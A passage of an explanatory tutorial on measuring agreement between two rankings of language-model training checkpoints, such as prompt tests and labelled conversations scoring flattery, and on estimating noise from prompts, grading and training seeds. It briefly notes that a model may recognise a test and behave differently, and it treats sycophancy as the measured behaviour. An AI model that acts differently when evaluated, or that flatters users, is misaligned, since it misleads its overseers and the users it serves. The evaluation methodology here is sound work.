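# Measuring agreement between two rankings of training checkpoints, and how uncertain it is

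## What it means for two sources to rank checkpoints the same way

Comparing checkpoint rankings is a way to test whether a measurement of a language model's behaviour can be trusted. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. They score each checkpoint for some behaviour, such as how often it flatters the user, and rank the checkpoints from least to most. They then score the same checkpoints by a second, unrelated method and look at how closely the two rankings match. The two usual measures of agreement are simple to calculate. Charles Spearman published one in 1904 and Maurice Kendall published the other in 1938. The comparison is difficult because it usually covers only four to eight checkpoints, and every score carries some error.

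### Checkpoints, runs and seeds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training. A training run is the whole process of adjusting the weights, from their starting values to the last update. Adjacent checkpoints are next to each other in training order. Developers set the starting weights at random and shuffle the training data. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so a new seed gives a new run of the same training setup.

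To study how much the seed matters, *PolyPythias* (2025) trained small language models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes and released about 7,000 checkpoints. Training was mostly very similar from seed to seed, apart from some outlier runs, but final scores differed a little. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained one-billion-parameter models with three different seeds. For some training datasets, the standard deviation between these runs reached 2 percentage points of accuracy on most tasks. All checkpoints from a single run share one seed, so a ranking of them describes that run but doesn't show how the checkpoints from a rerun with another seed would rank.

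Checkpoints differ more in some models than in others, which affects how much there is to rank. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy, the tendency to yield to the user without good reason, through 741 checkpoints of 30 open models. They supplied the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, had the user state the opposite opinion, and measured how much more often the model switched than after a neutral remark. In the open model OLMo-3 7B, this excess rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 only 2,000 steps into the next stage, which introduced training data containing instructions. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it showed no sustained trend over 53 checkpoints, so a ranking of them would mostly sort small fluctuations.

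### Two sources of evidence

An evidence source is any procedure that gives every checkpoint a score for the behaviour. The most common is a prompt-based test, in which the developer sends each checkpoint the same set of prompts and a person or a grading model counts the replies that show the behaviour. Such tests are easy to repeat, but their results depend on the choice of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives three reasons why the results may not carry over to ordinary use. The prompts may cover too few situations, they are deliberately unrepresentative of what users might send, and a model may recognise the test and behave differently.

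Their own comparison gives an idea of how much this can matter. They looked at types of misbehaviour whose rate in real ChatGPT use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive GPT-5-series models. Prompts that OpenAI had selected because they caused misbehaviour before predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, which is close to chance. Having the new model answer an unselected sample of earlier user conversations gave the right direction in 12 of 13. The gap is wide, although 13 cases are few and the researchers were testing their own method.

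A developer with a prompt test therefore looks for a second source with different weaknesses, such as hand-labelled usage logs. The second source is independent evidence to the extent that its errors have different causes from those of the first. Two tests that use the same prompts or grading model can agree because they share mistakes. Robotics has a similar problem. In *RACE* (2026), the two sources are a score that needs no robot trials and the success rate of the same checkpoints when they control the robot.

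Two sources seldom measure behaviour on the same scale. Prompts designed to provoke flattery will usually produce more of it than everyday conversation does, and a strict labeller counts fewer cases than a lenient one. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to estimate how often each of five OpenAI models misbehaves, and compared the estimates with rates in current ChatGPT traffic. For three of the models, the estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Yet when the researchers ranked the five models within each of 18 categories of misbehaviour, the rankings from the two sources tended to agree, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

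We can't tell whether 30% in one source matches 16% in another without knowing how to convert between them, but we can check whether both rank the same checkpoint highest. Many decisions also need only the order, such as which checkpoint to release or at which stage of training the behaviour grew. However, the order doesn't show the size of the gaps, so a difference of one point counts as much as a difference of ten.

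### An invented example with six checkpoints

In this invented example, a developer saves six checkpoints of one training run, C1 to C6 in training order, and wants to know how often each flatters the user. Source A is a test of 400 prompts. Source B is a set of 400 conversations per checkpoint, labelled by hand. Rank 1 is the checkpoint with the lowest rate of flattery.

| Checkpoint (invented data) | Source A: prompt test | Source B: labelled conversations | Rank in A | Rank in B |
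|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 12% | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | 15% | 11% | 2 | 3 |
| C3 | 16% | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| C4 | 21% | 14% | 4 | 4 |
| C5 | 22% | 17% | 5 | 6 |
| C6 | 30% | 16% | 6 | 5 |

The rates in source A are higher at every checkpoint, and the gap between the sources grows from 4 points at C1 to 14 points at C6. The two sources agree poorly on the rates but much better on the order of the checkpoints.

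### Kendall's tau: counting pairs

We can measure how well two sources agree by comparing the checkpoints in pairs. A pair is concordant if the same checkpoint scores higher in both sources, and discordant if one checkpoint scores higher in source A and the other scores higher in source B. With n checkpoints there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six checkpoints give 15.

In the invented example, 13 pairs are concordant and two are discordant. C1 and C4 are a concordant pair because C4 is higher in both sources, at 21% versus 12% in source A and 14% versus 8% in source B. In the first discordant pair, C3 is one percentage point above C2 in the prompt test and one point below it in the labelled conversations. In the second, C6 is 8 points above C5 in the prompt test and one point below it in the conversations.

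Kendall's tau is the surplus of concordant over discordant pairs, as a fraction of all pairs:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

For the invented example, tau = (13 − 2)/15 = 11/15 = 0.73. Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. At 0 there are as many discordant pairs as concordant ones. (Tied scores, which are neither, call for a variant of the formula.)

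Some readers find the plain share of matching pairs easier to grasp. In the example it is 13/15, or 87%. Language-model developers, including Magnusson and colleagues, call this share decision accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether cheap small models can be used to predict which of two training datasets will produce the better large model. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large model. With small models of 150 million parameters, it did in about 80% of pairs.

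The two measures contain the same information. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, give the proof, which takes one step. Without ties, every pair that is not concordant is discordant, so the discordant pairs number all pairs minus the concordant ones. Put this into the formula for tau and it becomes

tau = 2 × (concordant pairs / all pairs) − 1

and therefore

decision accuracy = (tau + 1)/2

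In the invented example, the conversion gives (0.73 + 1)/2 = 0.87, as expected. The conversion matters when reading published results because the same agreement looks more impressive as a percentage. The 80% decision accuracy that Magnusson and colleagues report corresponds to a tau of 0.60, and a decision accuracy of 50% corresponds to a tau of 0.

### Spearman's rho: comparing ranks

Spearman's rho starts from the ranks in the last two columns of the table. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on ranks instead of scores. Where there are no ties it reduces to a formula in d, the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks:

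rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

In the invented example, C1 and C4 have the same rank in both sources, and the ranks of the other four each differ by one. The sum of d² is therefore 4, and rho = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89.

The same data thus give a tau of 0.73 and a rho of 0.89, and both are correct. Rho squares the rank differences, so it falls a lot when a checkpoint is far out of place but only a little when two neighbours are swapped, as in both disagreements in the example. A tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another, and a reported "rank correlation" is hard to use if the report doesn't name the coefficient.

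Tau and rho don't change if a scale is stretched without changing the order. If C6 had scored 60% in the prompt test instead of 30%, both would be the same, but the ordinary correlation between the two columns of percentages would fall from 0.87 to 0.63. Two rankings can also agree closely overall and still disagree about a particular place. In the invented example, the prompt test ranks C6 as the most flattering checkpoint, while the labelled conversations rank C5 as the most flattering. A developer who only wants to find the best or worst checkpoint should check that place directly. For this purpose, *RACE* separately measures how often the few top-scoring checkpoints include the one that performed best.

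### Two real comparisons

Sheahan and Carroll also report a very close match, though they compared finished models from several companies rather than checkpoints of one run. They ranked the models by how often a grading model found something wrong in their replies to WildChat prompts, then compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of their 55 pairs had the same order. Rho was 0.97, and the pair counts give a tau of (53 − 2)/55, or 0.93.

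Two tests can share a name and rank checkpoints in nearly opposite ways. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three prompt-based tests of sycophancy on the same checkpoints of three model families. The tests measure how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. In all three families, the base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, ranked as the most sycophantic checkpoint in the objection test and the least sycophantic in the other two.

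Their scores for OLMo 3 7B cover four checkpoints: the base model, one after training on example answers, one after training on preferred and rejected answers, and the final model. Between the objection test and the opinion test, three of the six pairs are concordant and three discordant, so tau is 0. Between the opinion test and the advice test, five of the six pairs are concordant, so tau is 0.67. All three discordant pairs in the first comparison involve the base model, and tau would be 1 without it. The base model is also the hardest of the four to test. Base models often produce incoherent replies, which the researchers had to filter out, and in the advice test they were given a different prompt format. The tau of 0 may reflect a real difference between two kinds of sycophancy or the difficulty of testing a base model, and tau alone is not enough to tell which.

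### What a tau of 0.73 leaves open

Two rankings of six things sometimes match closely by luck, so chance alone might have produced the 0.73 in the invented example. The usual check is a p-value, which is the probability that two unrelated rankings would match at least as closely as the observed ones. Sheahan and Carroll give a p-value of about 5 in 10 million for the eleven models they compared with Petri. No p-value for six checkpoints can be nearly that small, because six checkpoints can be ordered in far fewer ways than eleven models.

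The true agreement may be higher than 0.73, because noise in the scores can lower the measured value. Each score comes from a finite sample, and its standard error is the typical size of the resulting error. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, reports that with 36 questions and a score near 50%, the interval extends about 16 points to either side. On a test of that size, the best-scoring checkpoints scored 7 to 11 points higher than they did on 500 samples, and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. Adding questions does not remove every kind of noise. When Heineman and colleagues scored the last 30 checkpoints of a model's training on a science test, accuracy still varied over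 a range of 1.7 points.

Even with 400 conversations per checkpoint, changing ten of the 2,400 labels in the invented example could raise tau from 0.73 to 1. Source B has 44 flattering conversations for C2 and 40 for C3, and 68 for C5 and 64 for C6. Five more flattering conversations with C3 and five more with C6 would have put all six checkpoints in the same order as the prompt test.

Even when a match is neither luck nor blurred by noise, both sources could be tracking something other than the behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll note that in their own result, WildChat and Petri may both be tracking the models' general quality rather than the serious failures that Petri is meant to find. With sycophancy, the suspected factor is often how firmly a model holds its answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate at which a model changes its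 answer mixes this firmness with the pull of the user's opinion, and that the later stages of training change the firmness far more than the pull. Huang and Cai's measurements point to the same problem. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B abandoned its verdict with a probability of 0.46 after a neutral remark that put no pressure on it.

When the checkpoints come from a single run, two sources may also agree just because both change over time. Anything that rises steadily during training, such as the length of the replies, will put the checkpoints in roughly the same order as a behaviour that also rises. In the invented example, the prompt-test scores rise from each checkpoint to the next, so ranking the six checkpoints by age alone gives the same tau with source B as the prompt test does, 0.73.

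## Measuring the noise in each checkpoint's score

If the developer in the invented example measured C5 a second time, the prompt test would probably not give exactly 22% again. The size of the difference would depend on what changed. The developer might draw new prompts, let the checkpoint answer the same prompts again, reword the prompts, use another grader, test a checkpoint saved slightly later, or repeat the training with a new seed. Each change adds a different kind of noise, which has to be estimated and reduced in a different way.

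### Which noise counts

Which kinds of noise matter depends on the claim. Suppose the developer is choosing which of the six saved checkpoints to release. The checkpoints' weights are fixed, so it doesn't matter how another training seed would have turned out. The prompts, answers, wording and grader still matter, because they can make a checkpoint's measured rate of flattery differ from its true rate.

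If the claim is that flattery grew late in this run, C5 represents all the checkpoints the developer could have saved around that time, and the differences between their scores count as noise. A claim about the recipe, such as that this training data makes models more flattering, also covers runs that nobody has carried out, so its uncertainty estimate must include seed noise.

| Source of noise | Claim about these saved weights | Claim about a stage of this run | Claim about a stage of the recipe |
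|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts | counts | counts | counts |
| Random sampling of answers | counts | counts | counts |
| Wording of prompts | counts | counts | counts |
| Grader | counts | counts | counts |
| Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise | leave out | counts | counts |
| Seed noise | leave out | leave out | counts |

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, express the main division as a formula. They studied networks that predict numbers, not language models, but the formula holds for any score:

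variance of a score = average variance with the trained model held fixed + variance between training runs

A claim about saved weights needs only the first term. A claim about a recipe needs both.

### The sample of prompts

For a score that is a share of prompts, the standard error from prompt sampling is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share and n the number of prompts. For C5 in the prompt test this is √(0.22 × 0.78/400) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 18% to 26%.

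| Checkpoint (invented data) | Source A | Standard error | Source B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 12% | 1.6 | 8% | 1.4 |
| C2 | 15% | 1.8 | 11% | 1.6 |
| C3 | 16% | 1.8 | 10% | 1.5 |
| C4 | 21% | 2.0 | 14% | 1.7 |
| C5 | 22% | 2.1 | 17% | 1.9 |
| C6 | 30% | 2.3 | 16% | 1.8 |

These figures describe one checkpoint at a time. Determining whether two checkpoints differ requires testing the difference between their scores, because scores on the same prompts share part of their error.

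Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. The prompts must also be separate draws. If the 400 prompts are 40 scenarios with ten variants each, variants of the same scenario will tend to get similar replies, and the formula will give too small a standard error. The developer should then calculate the flattery rate for each scenario and divide the standard deviation of the 40 rates by √40 to get the standard error.

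The formula also fails when a behaviour never occurs, because p = 0 gives a standard error of zero. A common substitute is the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit at 3/n. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used it in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they trained language models to reason in Greek. None of the 1,000 chains of reasoning they collected from an untrained model were in Greek, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

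Choosing better prompts can help, as can adding more. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subject areas of MMLU, a large test of exam questions, by how far each separated models relative to its noise. Scores on the top 16 areas predicted the order of larger models with decision accuracy 2.6 percentage points higher than scores on the full test. Of the 20 areas with the most labelling errors, half were also among the 20 ranked lowest. A developer who copies this method should choose the prompts using checkpoints other than the ones to be ranked, since otherwise the selection will favour prompts that separate those checkpoints by luck.

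### Random sampling of answers

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a checkpoint may flatter the user in one reply to a prompt and not in the next. Let p_i be the probability of a flattering reply to prompt i. The variance p(1 − p) in the formula above is the sum of two parts:

p(1 − p) = V + A

V is the variance of p_i between prompts. A is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which comes from the random choice of answers. With one answer per prompt, the usual standard error therefore already includes this noise, and adding it again would count it twice. With K answers per prompt, only the second part shrinks:

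standard error = √((V + A/K)/n)

To estimate A, the developer collects several answers (K) to each prompt, finds the share h_i of flattering answers to prompt i, and averages h_i(1 − h_i) × K/(K − 1) over the prompts.

For C5, p(1 − p) is about 0.172. Suppose that 0.08 of this comes from the random choice of answers and the rest from the prompts. Ten answers to each of the 400 prompts would reduce the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.6, and more answers to the same prompts could not reduce it below 1.5. One answer to each of 4,000 different prompts, which is the same total number of answers, would reduce it to 0.7. Collecting repeated answers is therefore mainly useful when good prompts are scarce.

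Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, measured both parts on a set of 83 competition maths problems. They sampled 32 answers to each problem and repeated the whole test with new random choices. Over three rounds, the scores of unchanged models had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.8 points. The choice of problems mattered much more. Their training method raised the score by 10.5 points, with a 95% interval of 5.8 to 15.6 when they allowed for the choice of problems.

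A developer can also remove the randomness by having the model always choose the most likely next word. This makes the test repeatable but changes what it measures. A checkpoint that would flatter in 40% of ordinary replies to a prompt might score 0 because the one reply it gives under this method is honest.

### The wording of the prompts

A change of wording can shift the answers to every prompt at once, so adding prompts with the same wording doesn't help. The developer has to write several versions of the instructions and score every checkpoint with all of them. If s is the standard deviation of a checkpoint's scores over K versions, the standard error of their average is

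standard error = s/√K

For a ranking, this overstates the problem. If a new wording raises the flattery rate of all six checkpoints by 5 points, their order stays the same. Only shifts that differ between checkpoints can change the ranking. To isolate them, the developer subtracts the average rate of all checkpoints under each wording from each checkpoint's rate under that wording before calculating s.

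Li and Ni (2026) show in *Measured or Real?* how large such differences can be. They tested language models on the 2,365 questions of ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, using 16 prompt versions that combined four wordings with four orders of the answer options. Averaged over these versions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 percentage points above Qwen2-1.5B. When they put two solved examples before each question, Qwen2-1.5B scored 16.6 points above Llama-3.2-3B. Both gaps were larger than noise could explain. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points, which does not match the result in either setting.

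Among 270 pairs of models on four tests, Li and Ni found 16 such reversals, and averaging the settings would have hidden 15 of them. Most involved Llama-3.2-3B, so reversals this large may be uncommon. On ARC-Easy, that model's drop disappeared when they presented the solved examples as earlier turns of a conversation. Prompt format still matters when comparing checkpoints across stages of training, because base models often need examples in the prompt and later checkpoints often don't. A ranking that mixes the two formats may partly reflect the format.

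They recommend averaging over wordings and answer orders that are interchangeable and that nobody would mention when reporting the result. For a setting that people do mention, such as the number of examples, they recommend a separate result for each value. They also recommend separate results in doubtful cases, because separating two settings that agree loses only some precision, while averaging two that disagree can lead to the wrong winner. Their error guarantees cover only the versions they tested, so a new wording could still behave differently.

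### The grader

A grader can make both random and systematic mistakes. To measure the random ones, the developer has the grader judge the same n replies twice. If the grader changes its verdict on a share c of them, its random mistakes add c/(2n) to the variance of the score. With 400 replies and 6% changed verdicts, the standard error from this source is 0.9 points. As with random answers, the usual formula already includes this variance when there is one verdict per prompt. Taking the majority of several verdicts on each reply reduces it.

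Systematic mistakes are harder to remove. Let h be the share of flattering replies that the grader catches and f the share of honest replies that it wrongly marks as flattering. Then

measured rate = f + (h − f) × true rate

If h and f are the same for every checkpoint, and h is larger than f, the measured rates are wrong but their order is right. If h or f varies between checkpoints, the order can be wrong too. Suppose the grader catches 90% of flattering replies, and C2 and C3 both really flatter in 11.8% of cases. If the false-alarm rate is 5% for C2 and 7% for C3, perhaps because C3 writes longer and warmer replies, the measured rates would be 15% and 17%. The two checkpoints would look different even though they flatter equally often, and using more prompts would make the false difference look more certain.

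People can estimate h and f by labeling a random sample of each checkpoint's replies without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. This takes many labels, because with 200 honest replies and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the standard error of f is 1.5 points, so a difference of 2 points between two checkpoints could easily go unnoticed. Once h and f are known, solving the equation for the true rate gives the corrected score, (measured rate − f)/(h − f).

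Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, scored the same outputs from two models against two sets of human reference labels. The models extract relationships from documents, such as who works for which company. The researchers compared how much worse each model did when a relationship spanned several sentences. With the original labels, this loss was larger for the first model by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 95% interval excluded zero. With a later, corrected set of labels, the difference was −0.005 and its interval included zero. Changing the grading model affects a score in the same way.

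Errors in the software around the grader can distort a checkpoint's score just as much. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a language model to judge whether Greek text was grammatical, and one of their trained models at first seemed to have got worse. A bug had left a stray marker at the start of its answers, which caused the judge to reject them. After the fix, the scores showed that the same model had improved. Reading a few dozen rejected replies from each checkpoint is a quick way to find such errors.

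### Movement between neighbouring checkpoints

A score also moves up and down as training goes on, even when the prompts and the grader stay the same. Heineman and colleagues measure this movement by the standard deviation of the scores m_1 to m_n of the last n checkpoints in a run:

s = √(sum of (m_i − average)² / (n − 1))

They then divide s by the average score to compare tests with different scales. The formula suits the end of training, when scores have mostly stopped rising. In the middle of training, a real trend would inflate s. To remove the trend, the developer can fit a straight line to the scores of neighbouring checkpoints, measure each score's distance from the line, and divide the sum of the squared distances by n − 2 instead of n − 1.

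In the invented example, suppose the developer has also kept two checkpoints just before C5 and two just after it. In training order, their scores on the prompt test are 21%, 24%, 22%, 20% and 23%. The fitted line is flat, and s = √(10/3) = 1.8 points. Part of this is answer noise, which has a variance of 0.08/400, or 2.0 in squared percentage points, based on the figures above. Subtracting this variance leaves 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3 for the checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

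Five checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the value calculated from five scores. The range is 0.7 to 1.8 times with 10 scores and 0.8 to 1.3 times with 30. Fitting a line to the five scores makes the first range slightly wider.

Saving more checkpoints takes little compute compared with training more models, so Heineman and colleagues investigated whether the standard deviation of the score over the last checkpoints could stand in for seed noise. They trained 20 models with one billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of the training data. Across tests, the standard deviation over the last checkpoints was closely related to the noise from starting weights (R² = 0.82), the noise from data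 order (R² = 0.86) and the up-and-down movement over the whole run (R² = 0.95). R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so 1 would mean that all the points fall on a line.

The result means that a test whose scores move a lot between checkpoints probably has large seed noise too. The two may still differ in size, and R² can't be used to convert one into the other. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics and programming, so we don't know whether the relation holds for flattery.

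Prompt-sampling noise is no substitute for measuring movement between checkpoints either. Heineman and colleagues found that some tests, such as the yes-or-no question set BoolQ, have little sampling noise, but their scores move a lot between checkpoints. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of a short warm-up on artificial data at six checkpoints of each run. The standard deviation of this benefit over the six checkpoints was 0.2 to 0.7 points on HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions on how a text continues, and 1.5 to 4.5 points on COPA, which has 100 questions on cause and effect.

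Yamaguchi and colleagues call a benefit stable if its average is larger than this standard deviation. This rule would be fairly strict if the six checkpoints were independent, because the average would have to exceed 2.4 standard errors. However, the six come from the same run, and the researchers trained most of their models only once, so a stable benefit could still be specific to one seed.

Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints reduces this noise. With k independent scores, the standard error falls to s/√k, so averaging the five scores around C5 would reduce it from 1.2 points to about 0.5. Heineman and colleagues tried this when they used models with 60 million parameters to predict the order of models with one billion. Averaging the last checkpoints of both raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average over 30 tests. On single tests the effect was smaller and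 sometimes negative. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag but fell from 79.9% to 79.0% on SocialIQA, a test about social situations. The average describes a stretch of training, so a developer who wants to release C5 itself still needs C5's own score.

### Scores with finer steps

Marking each reply only as flattering or not flattering discards information. A checkpoint that gives a flattering reply a probability of 49% can get the same mark as one that gives it 1%. Using the probability itself makes the score smoother.

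For tests with known correct answers, Heineman and colleagues replaced the share of correct answers with bits per byte, a measure based on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The ratio of the spread between models to the noise between checkpoints rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of programming tasks, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on a set of school maths problems. With models of 150 million parameters, decision accuracy for the average over 30 tests rose from 77.0% to 83.7%. The gains were largest on tasks that small models nearly always get wrong, where the share of correct answers gives little information.

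To measure flattery, the developer could write a flattering and an honest reply to each prompt and compare the probabilities each checkpoint gives them. This reduces noise but makes the test less like ordinary use, because the checkpoint doesn't write the reply. A less noisy score can also rank checkpoints less accurately. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that, on the same school maths problems, a score based on probabilities tracked training progress less closely than the share of correct answers did.

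### The training seed

Seed noise takes the most compute to measure, because the developer must train the model several times. The estimate is the standard deviation of the scores from M runs at the same stage. Heineman and colleagues first average the last few checkpoints of each run, which removes most of the movement between checkpoints. A developer who skips this step can instead subtract the variance caused by random answers and by movement between neighbouring checkpoints from the variance across runs.

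Madaan and colleagues provided an early set of reference values for large models. They trained ten seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights, and saved 21 checkpoints per model. The table gives their seed noise, averaged over the 21 checkpoints, and their prompt-sampling noise. They report the prompt-sampling noise as half the width of a 95% interval, and dividing it by 1.96 makes it comparable with a standard deviation.

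| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Half-width of 95% sampling interval | Sampling standard error | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 2.03 | 0.79 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 4.23 | 0.56 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| MMLU, cloze form | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

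Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed noise is generally well below the sampling interval, which is true when it is compared with the interval's half-width. Compared with the sampling standard error, seed noise is about half as large on HellaSwag, HumanEval and COPA, but it is larger on five of their 14 tests, including MMLU. Their runs all used the same order of training data, so varying the order too might have produced more variation.

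The last column is the Kendall's tau between the order of a model's 21 scores and their order in time, so 1 means that the score rose at every step. The value for MMLU is only 0.09 because the models were still guessing at this stage, with about 26% correct on questions with four options, so their checkpoints barely differed in what the test measures. A lack of questions was not the cause. In the cloze form, where the model completes the question with the text of an answer instead of picking a letter, the same models could already answer some questions, and the value rose to 0.95. A test with a small standard error can therefore still fail to rank checkpoints if they don't differ by more than the noise.

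### Why seed noise can be smaller than sampling error

The scores of ten separately trained models can differ by less than the sampling error of one score because the models all answer the same questions. If a test happens to contain many easy questions, all ten scores rise together and the differences between them stay small. The sampling error includes this variation from the choice of questions, but the standard deviation between seeds doesn't.

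The same quantities as before make this precise. Let p_i now be the share of training runs that would get question i right, and V the variance of p_i between questions. For a test with many questions, the variance between seeds is approximately

seed variance = (p(1 − p) − V)/n + C

C is the average covariance between questions, which is positive if a run that gets one question right tends to get others right too. When C is near zero, the seed variance is smaller than the sampling variance p(1 − p)/n by V/n. In the extreme case where every run gets the same 50 of 100 questions right, the sampling standard error is 5 points but the seed noise is zero.

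Real models are well short of this extreme. *PolyPythias* compared the individual answers of models that differed only in their seed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If it were also 0.5 for whether each answer was right or wrong, and C were zero, the seed noise would be about 0.7 times the sampling standard error.

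Unlike the rest of the formula, C doesn't shrink as the test gets longer. If one seed produces a model that does worse on a whole class of questions, its score will be lower whether the test has 100 questions or 10,000. On a large test, sampling error may therefore be tiny while seed noise remains.

### When training runs differ more than samples

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model three times on the same Greek data, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The researchers estimated the sampling error of such a test at ±3.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than every effect of training data or method that they had measured.

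The low score came from many questions failing together, as happens when C is large. The second model left out the requested answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and its score on logic questions was about 20 points lower. Three runs are too few to estimate the noise precisely, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Seed noise isn't always this large. Gkountouras and colleagues also trained their model three times, and its scores on the 83 maths problems had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, about the same as the noise from random answers. They updated the weights only about a dozen times, whereas the Greek training went through about 59,000 examples. The seed has less effect when training is short, which may explain part of the gap. On a set of 30 problems, further repeats gave a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

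Seed noise can also change over training, so one estimate may not suit all six checkpoints. Madaan and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant as their models improved. Zhan and colleagues, who trained their networks 50 times at each of several dataset sizes, found that the noise peaked sharply at intermediate sizes for some methods. At the worst peak, a single run had only a 5.9% chance of landing within 10% of the average. Their networks were much simpler than language models, and each run also drew new training data, so the peaks may not be the same size in language models. A developer who has the compute for a few extra runs should still measure seed noise at an early and a late stage.

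### Seed noise in behaviour

Most of this evidence concerns accuracy. There is less evidence on behavioural traits, and it is mixed. In the Greek experiment, some behaviours barely changed with the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek practically every time, though this is partly a ceiling effect, since a rate close to 100% has little room to vary. The typical length of their reasoning had room to vary but was still fairly similar, at 132, 148 and 152 words. In contrast, the rate at which they left out the answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

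*PolyPythias* includes three tests of how models treat gender, such as how often a model prefers the stereotypical version of a sentence. Scores on these tests varied widely across the ten seeds of each model size. The researchers suspect that the models' biases differed less than the scores did, and that the tests were unreliable because they had too few items and some poor ones. Their data can't show whether this is right, because every seed was scored on the same tests. If a second test of the same bias put the ten seeds in a similar order, the differences would probably be real.

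So a developer can't assume that flattery varies as little as reply length or as much as missed answer lines. Only two of the 50 models in *PolyPythias* were outliers, with accuracy far from that of the other seeds, and both had shown sudden jumps in their training error. With two or three runs, a developer could easily miss such an outlier or mistake it for normal variation.

### Adding up the noise for one checkpoint

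Independent sources of noise combine by adding their variances, not their standard errors. In the invented example, suppose the developer trains four more models with new seeds and tests them at the same stage as C5. Including C5's, the five scores are 22%, 19%, 25%, 21% and 28%. Their variance is 12.5 in squared percentage points. Subtracting 2.0 for random answers and 1.3 for movement between checkpoints leaves 9.2, so seed noise has a standard deviation of about 3.0 points. Because all five models answered the same prompts, this figure doesn't include noise from which prompts were sampled.

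| Claim about C5's 22% (invented data) | Variances to add | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These weights flatter at this rate | 4.3 (prompts and answers) | 2.1 points |
| Models at this stage of the run flatter at this rate | 4.3 + 1.3 (checkpoints) | 2.4 points |
| This recipe produces this rate at this stage | 4.3 + 1.3 + 9.2 (seeds) | 3.8 points |

The example uses one wording and assumes the grader's systematic errors are equal for all checkpoints. If the developer tests several wordings, all three rows should include the variance between wordings.

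The last row can overstate the uncertainty in a ranking. A seed that makes a model more flattering throughout training raises the rates of all six checkpoints without changing their order. The developer should therefore score all six stages in each of the five runs and compare the five rankings. If C6 ranks above C5 in every run, the order of these two stages doesn't depend much on the seed, even if their rates do. Without extra runs, the developer can't check this and should limit the claim to the saved weights.

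## Finding which neighbouring checkpoints are really separated

On the prompt test, C5 scores 1 point above C4, and C6 scores 8 points above C5. A ranking treats both gaps as one step up. But each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so noise alone could easily produce the smaller gap. To tell such cases apart, the developer needs the standard error of the difference between two scores and a rule for how large that difference must be to count the two checkpoints as a resolved pair. Except where noted, the calculations below concern the saved weights, so they leave out seed noise and movement between neighbouring checkpoints.

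### The standard error of a difference

If two checkpoints answer separate sets of prompts, their errors are independent and the variances add:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

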